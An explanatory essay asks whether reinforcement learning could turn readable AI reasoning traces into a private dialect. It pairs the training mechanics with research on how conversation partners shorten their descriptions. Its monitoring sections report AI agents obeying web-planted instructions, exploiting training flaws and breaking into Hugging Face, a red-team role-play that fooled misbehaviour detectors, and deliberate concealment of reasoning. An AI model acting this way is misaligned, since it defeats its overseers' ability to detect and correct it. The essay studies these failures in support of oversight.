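# Will reinforcement learning turn readable AI reasoning into a private dialect?

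## Reasoning traces, the training that shapes them, and who reads them

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Those steps are its reasoning trace, which many papers call a chain of thought. Developers and outside investigators read traces, or have other models read them, because a model that is about to cheat on a task often writes that it will. This works only while the traces stay in language that the reader understands. But much of the training rewards correct answers regardless of how the trace is worded, and some researchers have warned that the wording may drift as a result. In conversation, people who refer repeatedly to the same things shorten their descriptions into labels that outsiders find hard to understand. If traces changed in the same way, readers could misunderstand them even though they still looked like English.

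### The trace as working memory

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. At each step, the model processes the question and everything it has written so far, then computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats with the longer text. The model can therefore use a number from the third line when it produces the thirtieth, much as someone doing long division can use a figure on scrap paper.

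Models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models. For each token, information moves up through a fixed stack of layers. A result from the top of the stack can get back to the bottom only if the model writes it out as a token, so any sufficiently long chain of serial steps has to pass through the trace. On easier problems, a model may write a trace out of habit when it could have answered without one, and that trace is weaker evidence of how it reached the answer.

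METR's *Progress Report* (2026) confirms the point for more recent systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that none of them could carry out long serial reasoning without a trace. But the tasks models can manage without a trace are getting longer. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, measures these tasks by the time a person would need and finds that their length has doubled roughly every year, reaching about three minutes by mid-2026.

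### One step of training

Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards a model for a correct final result and does not score the trace. When a program checks the result automatically, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, an unusually pure case because the model began this training without first imitating any worked solutions.

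The prompt told R1-Zero to put its reasoning inside one pair of markers and its answer inside another. For each question, the training software drew 16 separate outputs from the model. A rule then compared each final answer with the known one, or ran the submitted code against test cases. (Correct use of the markers earned credit too.)

Suppose 4 of the 16 outputs end in the right answer, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The software subtracts the group's average score, 0.25, from each score, which leaves +0.75 for the correct outputs and −0.25 for the others. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make every token in the four correct outputs slightly more probable in its context, and every token in the other twelve slightly less. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This method is called group relative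 policy optimization, or GRPO. (DeepSeek also divides each difference by the spread of scores within the group, a step some later versions leave out.) R1-Zero went through 10,400 such steps with 32 questions in each, and its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Every token in an output gets the same credit, so the step that solved the problem and a stray phrase next to it both become more likely. 1a3orn (2025) compares this, in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, to an athlete who wins in red socks and wears them to every important game afterwards. Over many samples, a phrase unrelated to success should appear in wrong outputs as often as in right ones, so the increases and decreases in its likelihood should roughly cancel. But once an odd phrase has caught on, nothing in the procedure restores normal wording as long as the answers are still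 right.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), by contrast, the trainer supplies a question with a finished trace and answer, and adjusts the model to make each token of that example more probable. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) distinguishes SFT, which constrains the trace word by word, from RLVR, which constrains only the answer. If the examples are in ordinary English, SFT penalizes every departure from it.

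Commercial models usually get both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning. The released DeepSeek-R1, unlike R1-Zero, began with SFT on thousands of traces in a conversational style. Companies also haven't always kept the trace out of the scoring. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that in some training runs at OpenAI and Anthropic, the models that assigned rewards had accidental access to the traces.

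### Two penalties

Developers often add one or both of two deductions to the reward:

reward = correctness − λ × length − β × divergence

The length penalty, the term with λ (lambda), reduces the reward for each token written. At λ = 0.01, ten unnecessary tokens subtract a tenth of the reward for a correct answer. Some developers measure length relative to the other outputs in the same group, as *Self-Compression of Chain-of-Thought via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, but the incentive is the same. The penalty applies directly to the trace, but only to its length.

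The term with β (beta) is the KL penalty (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence), a deduction for moving away from the starting model's word probabilities. It is computed by taking text the current model writes and averaging the logarithm of how many times more probable that text is under the current model than under the starting model. Because the starting model learned from human writing, the penalty keeps the trace near ordinary language, and no other term in the formula does this.

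In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) show that when two phrasings are equally correct and one is a token shorter, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the shorter one by e^(λ/β), where λ and β are the weights of the two penalties. If β is 0.04, a λ of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 1.3, and a λ of 0.1 by about 12. If β is zero, there is no such limit, and the odds keep shifting towards the shorter phrasing for as long as training continues.

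Without a length penalty, outcome-based training does not generally favor shorter outputs. *Cliff* (2026) proves that GRPO lengthens outputs if and only if the correct ones in a group are longer than the incorrect ones. R1-Zero's traces grew steadily throughout its training. Anyone who expects traces to shrink as human descriptions do therefore has to identify what would shorten them, and a length penalty is the obvious candidate.

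The KL penalty is often weak or absent. DeepSeek set β at 0.001 for R1-Zero and replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained one every 400 steps, so the penalty only limited drift from a recent version. The developers of *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics questions, dropped the penalty because two copies of the model would not fit in their hardware's memory. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives a more principled reason to drop it. The penalty came from training on human feedback, where a second model, itself trained on the starting model's outputs, estimates the reward. An automatic check of the answer needs no such model. This argument addresses the accuracy of the reward but not the readability of the trace.

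### Why anyone reads traces

A monitor here is a person or model that reads traces to detect misbehaviour and took no part in the training that shaped them. Korbak and colleagues list cases in which models exploited flaws in their training or obeyed instructions planted on a web page, and wrote this in plain words, such as "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that in almost every setting it studied, monitors did substantially better with the trace than with the model's actions and outputs alone.

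In an exercise at Anthropic, a METR researcher played the part of a misbehaving model and, with modest effort, disabled or fooled the software meant to detect severe misbehaviour. But the researcher had kept notes along the way, and METR judged that monitors would have caught the scheme almost immediately if they had been able to read those notes.

Traces also help investigators reconstruct incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) used about 1,300 transcripts with raw traces to work out what the agents had done and why. OpenAI's deployment trace monitor was not running during the test. The company has since said that the monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, and OpenAI's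 *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists wider monitoring of traces among its remedies.

Some companies release a summary of the reasoning to outsiders instead of the raw text. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) caution in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that a summary can lose the original's hedging and backtracking and make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. A summary could also easily hide drift in the wording of the raw trace.

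Korbak and colleagues, a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, warned in a July 2025 paper that models' reasoning might not stay readable. In earlier training, nearly all the pressure on a model's language came from data that people had written or judged. Outcome-based training lacks that pressure, and they thought it "might no longer incentivise legibility", especially if companies greatly scaled it up. Their warning is an argument about incentives, with some support from experiments in 2020 and 2022 in which language models drifted away from legible English. They also noted that early training on human text leaves models with a strong tendency to use words as people do, which works against such drift.

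Later evidence is mixed. OpenAI tracked monitorability through two of its large training runs and found no material loss, with a gain in the early steps. It called these only two data points and did not rule out harm at much larger scale. By September 2026 the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was writing that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay that quotes him, connects this to GPT-6 Astra, a model that can do much more without a reasoning trace and has more control over what its traces contain. That is a serious problem for monitors, but it is different from drift, because reasoning that is never written down has no words whose meaning could change.

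### Legible, monitorable, faithful

Legibility is one of three properties of a trace that are easily confused. It is how well an outside reader can follow what the trace says. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) grades it from 0, for gibberish or a language other than the user's, to 4, for text that is easy to follow throughout. Confused or mistaken reasoning can still earn a 4. The paper separately scores coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the steps a reader would need to reach the answer. In its tests, which used a language model as the grader, five models from 2025 averaged between 97% and 100% of the top legibility score. The scale can miss a model's use of a familiar word in a new sense, because a reader who assumes the usual sense will still find the text easy to follow.

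Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict or detect a behaviour of interest from the reasoning trace. It depends on both the monitor and the trace, so a more capable monitor can raise it even if the trace stays the same.

A trace is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Reasoning traces have a poor record on this. *TRACE* (2026) summarises the main findings: models' explanations can misreport what drove their answers, answers often stay the same when experimenters cut short or corrupt the trace, and reasoning models that exploit a hint mention it less than half the time.

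Li and colleagues show how widely these properties can diverge. They had a model look for security flaws in code. Removing an internal signal associated with finding a flaw changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random signals changed it in 5 to 11. This is modest evidence that the stated reasoning had some connection to the computation. A jury of three language models then judged the same model's analyses, given the code, the trace and the reference answer. The jury agreed with the human verdict 42% of the time, less than the 53% it would have scored by always answering "correct". In one case it accepted a confident explanation of a memory error that could not occur. In a second study, on whether a hint from an authority had changed a model's answer, the monitor sorted the cases correctly, but seven kinds of internal analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism,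 so the traces' faithfulness remained unverified.

A private dialect would make reasoning traces less legible and harder to monitor, but it wouldn't necessarily make them less faithful. A trace could record the computation exactly while using words in ways that only the model does.

### Five kinds of unreadable text

People who complain of unreadable traces may mean any of five things. One is compressed text, which drops articles, connectives and whole steps, and refers to earlier ideas by short labels. In the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant likened some traces to the notes on their own phone, "my shorthand I use that evolved over time". Another is semantic drift, in which familiar words take on new meanings. OpenAI's o3, for instance, wrote "watchers" to mean people who might be reading its trace. The same participant thought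 semantic drift was harder for a reader than compression. There is good reason to agree, because readers can recognize shorthand when they see it but may not notice that a common word has a new meaning.

Mixed languages, as when R1-Zero switched between English and Chinese, make reasoning harder to read, but a translator can mostly fix this. Degenerate repetition is a loop of repeated words that appears to serve no purpose. 1a3orn suggests that these loops may be accidents that training rewarded, or that they may help a model get unstuck by filling its recent context with something else. Either way, a monitor learns little from the loops but can easily detect them.

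Finally, deliberate concealment is a model's attempt to hide its reasoning from a reader, an aim the other four don't require. 1a3orn sees no easy way for it to arise as long as training doesn't depend on what the trace contains. Identifying it requires different evidence, such as tests of whether traces become more obscure when a model has something to hide.

Only compression and semantic drift have a clear parallel in the conversation experiments, where partners shorten their descriptions and settle on meanings of their own. In a model, such a process would produce an idiolect, the language habits of a single speaker, which here means one model or even one training run. Sullivan and Koller report that separate runs from the same starting model, on the same data, developed distinct habits. If that holds for larger systems, a model might be poor at monitoring another model trained from the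 same starting point.

"Private" here means hard for a monitor to understand in practice. Philosophers since Wittgenstein have argued over whether there could be a language that only its speaker could ever understand, but a trace can defeat a monitor without meeting that standard. A patient reader with enough samples could probably learn a model's idiolect, but monitors have to read a great deal of text quickly and without a glossary. Even METR's investigators, who had days on OpenAI's premises and access to the raw traces, put angle brackets around parts of their paraphrases where they were unsure what the agent had meant.

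## The picture-matching game: how two partners shorten their descriptions

Much of what psychologists know about how conversation partners shorten their descriptions comes from one laboratory task, the repeated reference game. Two people each have a copy of the same set of pictures. One, the director, knows which picture is the target and describes it, and the other, the matcher, has to pick it out. After they work through the whole set, the experimenter shuffles the pictures and the pair starts again.

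Krauss and Weinheimer reported in 1964 that partners shorten their descriptions as they refer to the same picture repeatedly. The director, the partner who describes the pictures, might begin with "the one that looks like an upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and by the end say only "martini".

### From 41 words to 8

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, ran what is now the classic version. They used tangrams, silhouettes put together from the seven pieces of an old Chinese puzzle. A tangram may look a little like a rabbit or a kneeling person, but it has no agreed name. (In a pilot with pictures of common animals, many directors simply said "the zebra" from the start, which left nothing to negotiate.)

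Eight pairs of Stanford students played the game, with the two partners separated by a screen and each given cards showing the same 12 figures. One partner, the director, described the figures so that the other, the matcher, could put the cards in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked. Each pair did this six times in about 25 minutes, with an error rate of 2%. Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth. The steepest drop came between the first and second rounds, and the counts had almost levelled off by the end.

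One director introduced a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". In the second round the director said "the person ice skating that has two arms?", with a rising tone that invited the matcher to object. The director had dropped the questioning tone by the third round, and from the fourth said "the ice skater". The description of another figure shortened less directly. It started as something like an angel flying away, became "the flying one" in the third round, and only later settled as "the angel".

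The labels themselves shrank less than the fall from 41 words to 8 suggests, because the count covers everything the director said about a figure. In the first round, that included 85 self-corrections and answers to the matcher's requests for more detail, which came up for 36% of figures. In the sixth and last round, there were 6 self-corrections, and the matcher asked for more detail on 3% of figures. By then, 84% of figures took a single exchange in which the director named the figure and the matcher said okay.

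In the first round, directors' descriptions got shorter by about 4.6 words with each successive position, possibly because fewer cards were left to choose from. By the sixth round, they got shorter by only 0.4 words per position, although the number of remaining cards shrank just as fast. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs conclude that directors had come to rely on descriptions the pair had already accepted. That is probably right, though a director already down to eight words has fewer words left to cut.

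The partners build up common ground, the knowledge and beliefs that they share and know that they share. Clark and Brennan call the process of keeping it up to date "grounding" (*Grounding in communication*, 1991). In the game, the director offers a description and the matcher accepts it, asks for more, or proposes something else. Either partner can come up with the label the pair ends up using. One director struggled to describe a figure that seemed to be carrying an upside-down hat. The matcher asked whether it was the guy pointing to the left, and the director used that description in the next round.

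Older theories assumed that speakers look for the shortest phrase that will identify the object. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue that partners instead minimise their joint effort, which is all the work both do before they agree on which object is meant. This explains why directors often began with a description they suspected was inadequate and let the matcher help fix it. It also explains why descriptions got shorter, because one that both partners have accepted takes less work to use again.

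### When the listener cannot answer

If shortening depends on the matcher's acceptance, speakers should shorten their descriptions less when the matcher is silenced. Krauss and Weinheimer tested this in 1966 with speakers who gave instructions over an intercom. *Listeners as Co-Narrators* (Bavelas, Coates and Johnson, 2000) reports that these speakers used more words when the experimenters reduced or removed the listener's feedback. In a similar task in 1977, Krauss and other colleagues only delayed the feedback, and speakers again used more words.

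Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also cite the 1966 study as showing that people do not shorten their repeated references as much when they talk into a tape recorder. Using a tape recorder removes both the partner and the partner's replies, so this comparison cannot separate their effects. People may still shorten their references somewhat when nobody is listening, so repetition alone may account for part of the effect.

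### What drops out and what survives

These early studies were small, and word counts reveal little about which words disappear. In *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019) moved the game online and released a corpus of more than 15,000 utterances. Players typed in a chat box and used the same 12 tangrams as the Stanford students. The main analysis covers 83 pairs. Software showed the director one target at a time, the matcher clicked on a figure, and both saw whether the choice was right. Each pair went through the 12 figures six times.

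Directors got two kinds of feedback here: the matcher's messages, often questions such as "is it standing?", and the matcher's clicks. Three quarters of matchers sent at least one message in the first round, but only 4% did in the last. After a correct click, directors shortened their next description of that figure more than they did after a wrong one. The effect did not appear on the very next turn, when the target was a different figure, so a general change in mood or attention is unlikely to explain it. This is a correlation, because the errors were not assigned at random, but it fits the intercom results. It also shows that directors could adjust without verbal feedback, just by seeing which figure the matcher had clicked.

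Between the first and last rounds, directors cut 94% of pronouns, 93% of conjunctions and 91% of articles and similar words, but only 59% of nouns. Hawkins and colleagues found that the lost words were closer together grammatically than this telegram-like pattern would suggest. They used a parser to link each word to the one it depends on, then counted the links between every two words that vanished from one round to the next. The average was 2.77, compared with 2.90 to 2.99 if words were deleted at random and more than 3 if mainly function words were deleted.

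The gap is small, but it appeared in every round. It means that speakers tended to drop whole phrases rather than scattered words. The skater's director dropped the phrase about the arms once it was no longer needed, instead of wearing the sentence down to "person skate two arm". Small words disappeared largely because speakers dropped the phrases that contained them, so the shortened description is often good English. Anyone can understand "the ice skater", but someone who missed the earlier rounds may not know which figure it refers to.

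Hawkins and colleagues expected distinctive words to last as partners shortened their descriptions. They measured distinctiveness by counting how many of the 12 figures a director had used a word for in the first round. "Rabbit" might apply to one figure, while "the" applies to nearly all of them. The most distinctive word in a first description survived to the last round between 24% and 31% of the time, compared with 2.5% to 6.6% for a word picked at random, so even the most distinctive word usually disappeared. About 43% of the words in the final descriptions had not been in the first one. Some were near-synonyms of earlier words, like "leg" for "foot", and one pair did not use its eventual label, "portrait", until the third round.

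### Why pairs end up with different labels

Most of this research follows the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 account of convention. Lewis held that a convention is partly arbitrary, because another solution would have worked as well, and stable, because people who expect each other to stick to it have no reason to change. Both features show up in the corpus. Hawkins and colleagues represented each description as a list of numbers, in which words with similar uses get similar values, and compared the lists. As the game went on, a pair's successive descriptions of a figure became more alike, while different pairs' descriptions of the same figure grew steadily less alike.

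For one figure, several pairs settled on "ghost", "flying" or "angel", while many others settled on a label of their own. Pairs' first descriptions tend to overlap because they list several features at once. One player began with "person raising their arms up like a choir singer" and finished with "choir singer", but another pair could just as well have kept the raised arms.

It is less clear why a pair settles on one label rather than another. Directors may have favourite labels from the start and add detail only until they are sure that the matcher understands. Or they may have no firm preference, try one of several acceptable descriptions, and keep whatever works, in which case the choice is a matter of chance. The experiment rules out a strong preference that everyone shares, but it doesn't rule out either of these explanations. In both cases, the pair keeps the label because the matcher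 keeps picking the right picture.

Tangrams may make the process look neater than it usually is, because they are separate objects, which people tend to name. Hawkins and colleagues point out that players who had to talk about events, or about how several objects relate, might have developed descriptions with more verbs and prepositions.

### Figures the pair never discussed

A label for one figure could work like a person's name, in that knowing it doesn't help you guess what to call anyone else. Or the pair could have come to see a whole family of shapes in the same way. Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025) tested these two possibilities with 151 pairs in *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*. Each person first typed descriptions of 20 tangrams alone. The pairs then played five rounds of the game with ten other figures, swapping roles each round, and afterward described the original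 20 again, this time for each other. The researchers had chosen the figures in groups of three lookalikes, so each figure in the game resembled two of the 20 that were left out of it.

Five of the figures came up as the target in every round. The other five came up only once each, at different points, as a control for practice. Descriptions shortened much more for the recurring figures, and matchers also became faster and more accurate on them. This is good evidence that shortening depends on having talked about the particular figure before. If players had become terse only because they were used to the task or tired of it, they should also have given short descriptions of the control figures that came late.

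Partners also described the undiscussed lookalikes slightly more similarly after the game than before it, by about 0.03 on a scale where identical descriptions score 1. The practice control gives much weaker support here, because lookalikes of the recurring figures gained only about 0.01 more than lookalikes of the figures that came up once, and the difference was not statistically significant. Ji and colleagues cite a Bayes factor of 15.5 as strong evidence for this difference, but that is just the 94% probability they also report, expressed as odds, so it adds no further evidence. Some of the convergence may come from the session as a whole, including the fact that people wrote only the second set of descriptions for a partner.

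Partners also agreed more on a new figure the more closely it resembled the figures they had settled on labels for, and this result fits the idea of generalisation better. Together, the results make it likely that conventions spread to similar things, but the spread in this experiment was slight.

### Four conditions for shortening

Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, offer a model that helps to show what the shortening needs. A speaker scores each possible description by how well it would work, minus what it costs to produce:

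score = (1 − w) × log(chance that the listener picks the target) − w × cost

The weight w sets how much effort matters relative to being understood, and the speaker tends to choose the description with the highest score. Suppose there are 12 figures, w is 0.02 and each word counts as 1 unit of effort. The 13-word martini description gives a new listener a 90% chance of picking the right figure and scores −0.36. "Martini" alone gives that listener a 1 in 12 chance and scores −2.46, so the speaker tends to start with the long description. Once the listener has learned the label and gets it right 90% of the time, "martini" scores −0.12. With these numbers, the short label scores higher than the long description once it works about 70% of the time.

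In the model, both partners revise their beliefs about what words mean to the other after each exchange, because the scores would never change if the listener never learned. In the experiments, descriptions typically shrank to one or two words within three to six repetitions.

The first condition is that the same things keep coming up. The most direct evidence comes from the control figures in the study by Ji and colleagues, which appeared only once. Practice at the game did not produce the same shortening for these figures.

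The speaker must also have a reason to save effort. If w is zero, "martini" and the full description score the same once the listener understands both, and nothing favours the shorter one. None of these experiments varied how much effort a word takes, so the evidence for this condition is indirect and rests on how well the idea of saving effort explains what speakers do. Hawkins and colleagues also saw shorter descriptions overall in typed chat than Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs had in speech, and attributed the difference to typing.

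Speakers learn from feedback when they can safely shorten a description. The intercom studies varied this feedback, and the online corpus suggests that being told only "right" or "wrong" can be enough. The tape-recorder result is a reason not to call feedback strictly necessary, but people shorten their descriptions less without it.

The last condition is shared memory. The matcher understands "the ice skater" in the sixth round because both partners remember the first round. Directors who get a new matcher go back to longer descriptions.

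## What outsiders understand: overhearers, new partners and notes to oneself

A label such as "martini" works for the pair that settled on it. How well an outsider understands it depends on how much of the game they heard and whether the speaker was trying to help them.

### Hearing every word

Clark and Bangerter (2004), in *Changing ideas about reference*, begin with a simple view that they attribute to the philosopher John Searle. A speaker refers to a dog by using an expression intended to pick out that dog for the listener. If that were all, an overhearer who caught every word should be able to identify the dog about as well as the person addressed.

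Schober and Clark tested this in *Understanding by addressees and overhearers* (1989). Overhearers listened to pairs playing the picture-matching game and tried to pick the same pictures, but could not speak to either partner. The matchers' choices were nearly perfect. The overhearers got about 80% right in the first round and about 90% by the fourth, according to *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (2025), in which Wang, Li and colleagues gave AI models the overhearer's task.

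Schober and Clark attributed the gap to the difference in roles. *It Couldn’t Help But Overhear* (2024) summarises their view that partners actively build an understanding together, while overhearers only consume the product. If the matcher recognises the skater straight away, the description stops, even if an overhearer is still deciding between two figures. Wang and colleagues note that an overhearer may also recognise a figure early and have to wait, or recognise it late and fall behind.

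The result fits this explanation, but it doesn't rule out a simpler one. People may pay less attention to a conversation they aren't part of, and that alone would make them somewhat less accurate.

### Arriving late

Other overhearers started listening at the third round, when the pair had already settled many of its labels. They did worst of all, at 68% to 73%, even when they could stop and restart the recording to give themselves more time to think.

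They scored around 20 points lower than people who had listened from the start, who reached 90% in the fourth round. Some of that difference is probably due to practice, since the early listeners had already worked through the pictures several times. The rest is because the later listeners had not heard the long descriptions that the labels came from.

Of the people in these experiments, the late overhearer most resembles a monitor that reads only finished reasoning traces, because the monitor begins reading after the model has picked up whatever wording it learned in training. But a late overhearer still heard a pair use the same labels over successive rounds, while a monitor may see a given phrase only once.

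### Single descriptions out of context

Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues, in *Idiosyncratic but not opaque* (2025), gave outsiders even less information. They showed transcripts from an online version of the game with 12 tangrams to people who had not played. Each transcript covered one description of one figure and any replies. In the first test, 60 readers saw transcripts from 40 games in random order, so they could not follow any one group's history. They still chose the right figure 62% of the time, compared with 8.3% for random guessing.

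If shortening makes labels private, outsiders should find descriptions from the last round harder to understand than those from the first. They did, but not by much. In the first test, the odds of a right answer (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) were 0.77 times as high for last-round descriptions as for first-round ones. The plausible range was 0.53 to 1.10, which includes 1, meaning no difference. A second test used 2,392 transcripts from 163 games and gave a clearer ratio of 0.64, with a range of 0.47 to 0.85. If readers got 65% of the first-round descriptions right, that ratio would mean they got about 54% of the last-round ones right.

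Longer descriptions were slightly easier for outsiders to understand in one test and made no clear difference in the other. How closely a description resembled what other groups had said was a much better predictor than its length. Readers did better with wording that many groups might have used than with wording peculiar to one group. Boyce and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is less secure than the main result, but it suggests that a short label need not be obscure.

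In some games the matchers could write back freely, and in others they could only send one of four emoji. The loss of clarity between the first and last rounds was smaller in the emoji games. The researchers suggest that small groups with rich communication can move further from ordinary associations because their members can check that they still understand one another.

The pictures, however, accounted for the most variation, more than differences between readers did. Some tangrams were much easier than others to identify from a description. A figure that clearly looks like a rabbit will probably get a label that outsiders can use, no matter how long the pair has been playing.

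### Reading the history without taking part

Unlike the original matchers, these readers had not seen the earlier rounds or taken part in them. In a further experiment, Boyce and colleagues tried to measure the effects of these two differences separately. They picked ten games in which the players had understood each other well, greatly shortened their descriptions and settled on unusual labels. Each of 196 new readers went through all 72 descriptions from one game, either in the original order or shuffled.

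Reading in order roughly doubled the odds of a correct choice (a ratio of 2.24). Having been a player in the game multiplied the odds by a further 4.35. If readers of the shuffled descriptions were right 60% of the time, these ratios would put readers of the ordered ones at about 77% and the original players at about 94%. (The 60% is only an illustration, and the calculation ignores small changes from round to round.)

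This supports Schober and Clark's view that taking part helps people understand in a way that hearing every word does not. But the comparison is imperfect because, as Boyce and colleagues acknowledge, the players and the later readers may have put in different amounts of time and effort.

Even the shuffled readers saw descriptions from only one game, so they could get used to its players' ways of describing things, and after every choice they learned whether they had been right. Readers improved as they went along. A monitor that gets no feedback on what a phrase meant can't learn this way.

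The researchers also tested CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their captions. On its own, it picked the right tangram 31% of the time. They then trained a small additional network on part of the collection to turn CLIP's scores into choices, which raised accuracy on the remaining descriptions to 55%. The model received each description in isolation, so general associations between words and shapes are enough to identify many of the figures. However, the 55% overstates what a complete newcomer could do, because the added network had been trained on other descriptions of the same 12 pictures.

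### A new partner

An overhearer has to interpret words meant for someone else. A new partner is also an outsider, but the speaker can adjust to them. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) had pairs play six rounds of a game and then replaced the matcher with someone who had not seen it. As Hawkins and colleagues recount in *From partners to populations*, directors dropped the short labels and went back to descriptions about as long as their first ones. They then shortened these again over six more rounds as they worked out labels with the new partner.

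Errors stayed at around 2.3% throughout, even though the new matchers knew as little about the old labels as a late overhearer would. The directors expected the difficulty and prevented mistakes by using more words. This also shows that directors can still describe a figure clearly once they have a short label for it, and that they keep the label for the person who knows it.

### What belongs to a partner and what transfers

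Speakers must learn something general from their conversations, or every community would have to begin again with each new pair. The model from Hawkins and colleagues, in which speakers weigh being understood against effort, accounts for this by keeping beliefs at two levels. One level concerns what words mean to a particular partner, and the other what they mean to people in general. After some exchanges with partner k, the speaker updates both:

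P(φₖ, Θ | Dₖ) ∝ P(Dₖ | φₖ) × P(φₖ | Θ) × P(Θ)

Dₖ is what the speaker has observed with that partner, φₖ (phi) is the set of meanings the partner uses, and Θ (theta) describes the meanings people in the community tend to share. The left side is how strongly the speaker should now believe in a given combination of φₖ and Θ. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to".

Of the three factors on the right, the first is how well a candidate set of meanings explains what the partner has said and chosen so far. The second is how likely someone from this community would be to use those meanings, and the third is how plausible the assumed description of the community was to begin with. With no observations, only the last two matter, and the speaker treats the partner as a typical member of the community. As observations build up, the first factor comes to dominate, and the speaker can rely on meanings that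 hardly anyone else would share.

An example with invented numbers shows how much success with one partner carries over to others. Suppose a director thinks there is a 10% chance that "martini" is a natural name for the figure, which 80% of people would understand, and a 90% chance that it is an odd name, which only 10% would understand. The director should then expect a stranger to understand it 17% of the time. Once one partner has clearly understood it, the director can use it with that partner almost without risk. But one person's understanding is weak evidence about everyone else's, so the estimate for the next stranger rises only to 43%. After a second partner has understood it too, the estimate is 71%.

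This matches the partner swap, where directors had evidence from only one person and went back to long descriptions. The model also predicts that labels should carry over more readily as a speaker meets more people who accept them. Hawkins and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment in which members of eight-person communities played a drawing game with each other in turn. People returned to fuller drawings after the first few changes of partner, but with later partners their opening drawings increasingly resembled the ones they had already settled on. The results fit the prediction, but the evidence is weak because the study had only four communities.

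In this model, an outsider who sees only a single late description lacks the evidence Dₖ and can interpret the description only through Θ, the general knowledge of how people use words. This is why outsiders can understand labels close to common usage without context, but not peculiar ones. Someone who reads the whole history gains much of the missing evidence but still can't test a guess by asking.

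### Drawings with and without feedback

The established meanings of words give an outsider some help, even when a pair has narrowed or stretched them. Drawings help in a different way, because a picture usually resembles its subject. In *Foundations of representation* (2007), Garrod, Fay and colleagues studied what happens to this resemblance when people play a game like Pictionary, repeatedly drawing the same concepts for a partner to identify.

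In the first experiment, repetition alone did not turn pictures into simple symbols. The drawings became more complex over the rounds when the person drawing got no feedback from the person identifying them, and simpler when that partner could respond. The researchers concluded that simplification requires feedback and interaction. In a second experiment, they found that the degree of interaction affected how the signs developed. Fay, Garrod and colleagues, in *Understanding Interactive Graphical Communication*, likewise found that partners' drawings grew more alike and more refined, and that the amount of refinement depended on how much the partners could interact.

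This effect is stronger than in the tape-recorder study, where speakers still shortened their descriptions, but by less. People drawing without feedback probably added detail because they could not tell whether a drawing had worked, and more detail was the safest way to help a partner who could not ask for it.

The third experiment in *Foundations of representation* showed drawings from the first experiment to people who had taken no part in making them, and these outsiders had trouble identifying what the drawings stood for. Garrod and colleagues attribute this to information moving from the sign into its users' memory. At first, a drawing has to show enough of the concept for the partner to recognise it. Later, a few lines are enough to remind the partner of the earlier drawing, but they can't remind someone who never saw it.

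### Notes to oneself

The people who drew without feedback were still drawing for somebody else. Someone writing a note to themselves also gets no feedback, but has much less reason to add detail, because the reader will know nearly everything the writer knows.

In 1968, Krauss, Vivekananthan and Weinheimer asked people to name colours, either so that another person could pick them out or so that they could do so themselves later. The participants then tried to identify colours from the names. They did best with names they had written themselves, less well with names strangers had written for another reader, and worst with names strangers had written for their own use. Fussell and Krauss found the same order in 1989 with abstract line drawings.

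Messages that strangers wrote for a reader and messages they wrote for themselves both came from someone else's mind, so the difference in how well people understood them shows what is lost when the writer isn't trying to be understood. The writers could use their own notes successfully, so the notes were not simply careless or empty. They contained enough for a person who remembered, or could easily recreate, the thought behind them. For example, someone might call a colour "grandmother's kitchen" because it reminds them of that room, and the name would work well for them but not for a stranger.

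Hawkins and colleagues observe that the labels partners reach at the end of a repeated game are at least as short as the descriptions people write for their own later use. People writing for themselves can be brief from the start because they already have the knowledge that conversation partners must build up over several rounds.

### A partial loss

Outsiders partly succeeded in all of these experiments. In the first round, overhearers who listened from the beginning made about 20 more errors per hundred choices than the matchers, and by the fourth round they made about 10 more. Those who arrived late made roughly 30 more. Readers of isolated descriptions got 62% right. If they either knew the answer or guessed at random among the 12 figures, they knew it about 59% of the time. In the drawing and note-writing studies, outsiders were also at a disadvantage but still understood some of the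 material. Boyce and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Clark and Schaefer in which overhearers could often tell which object a pair meant even when the pair tried to hide it from them.

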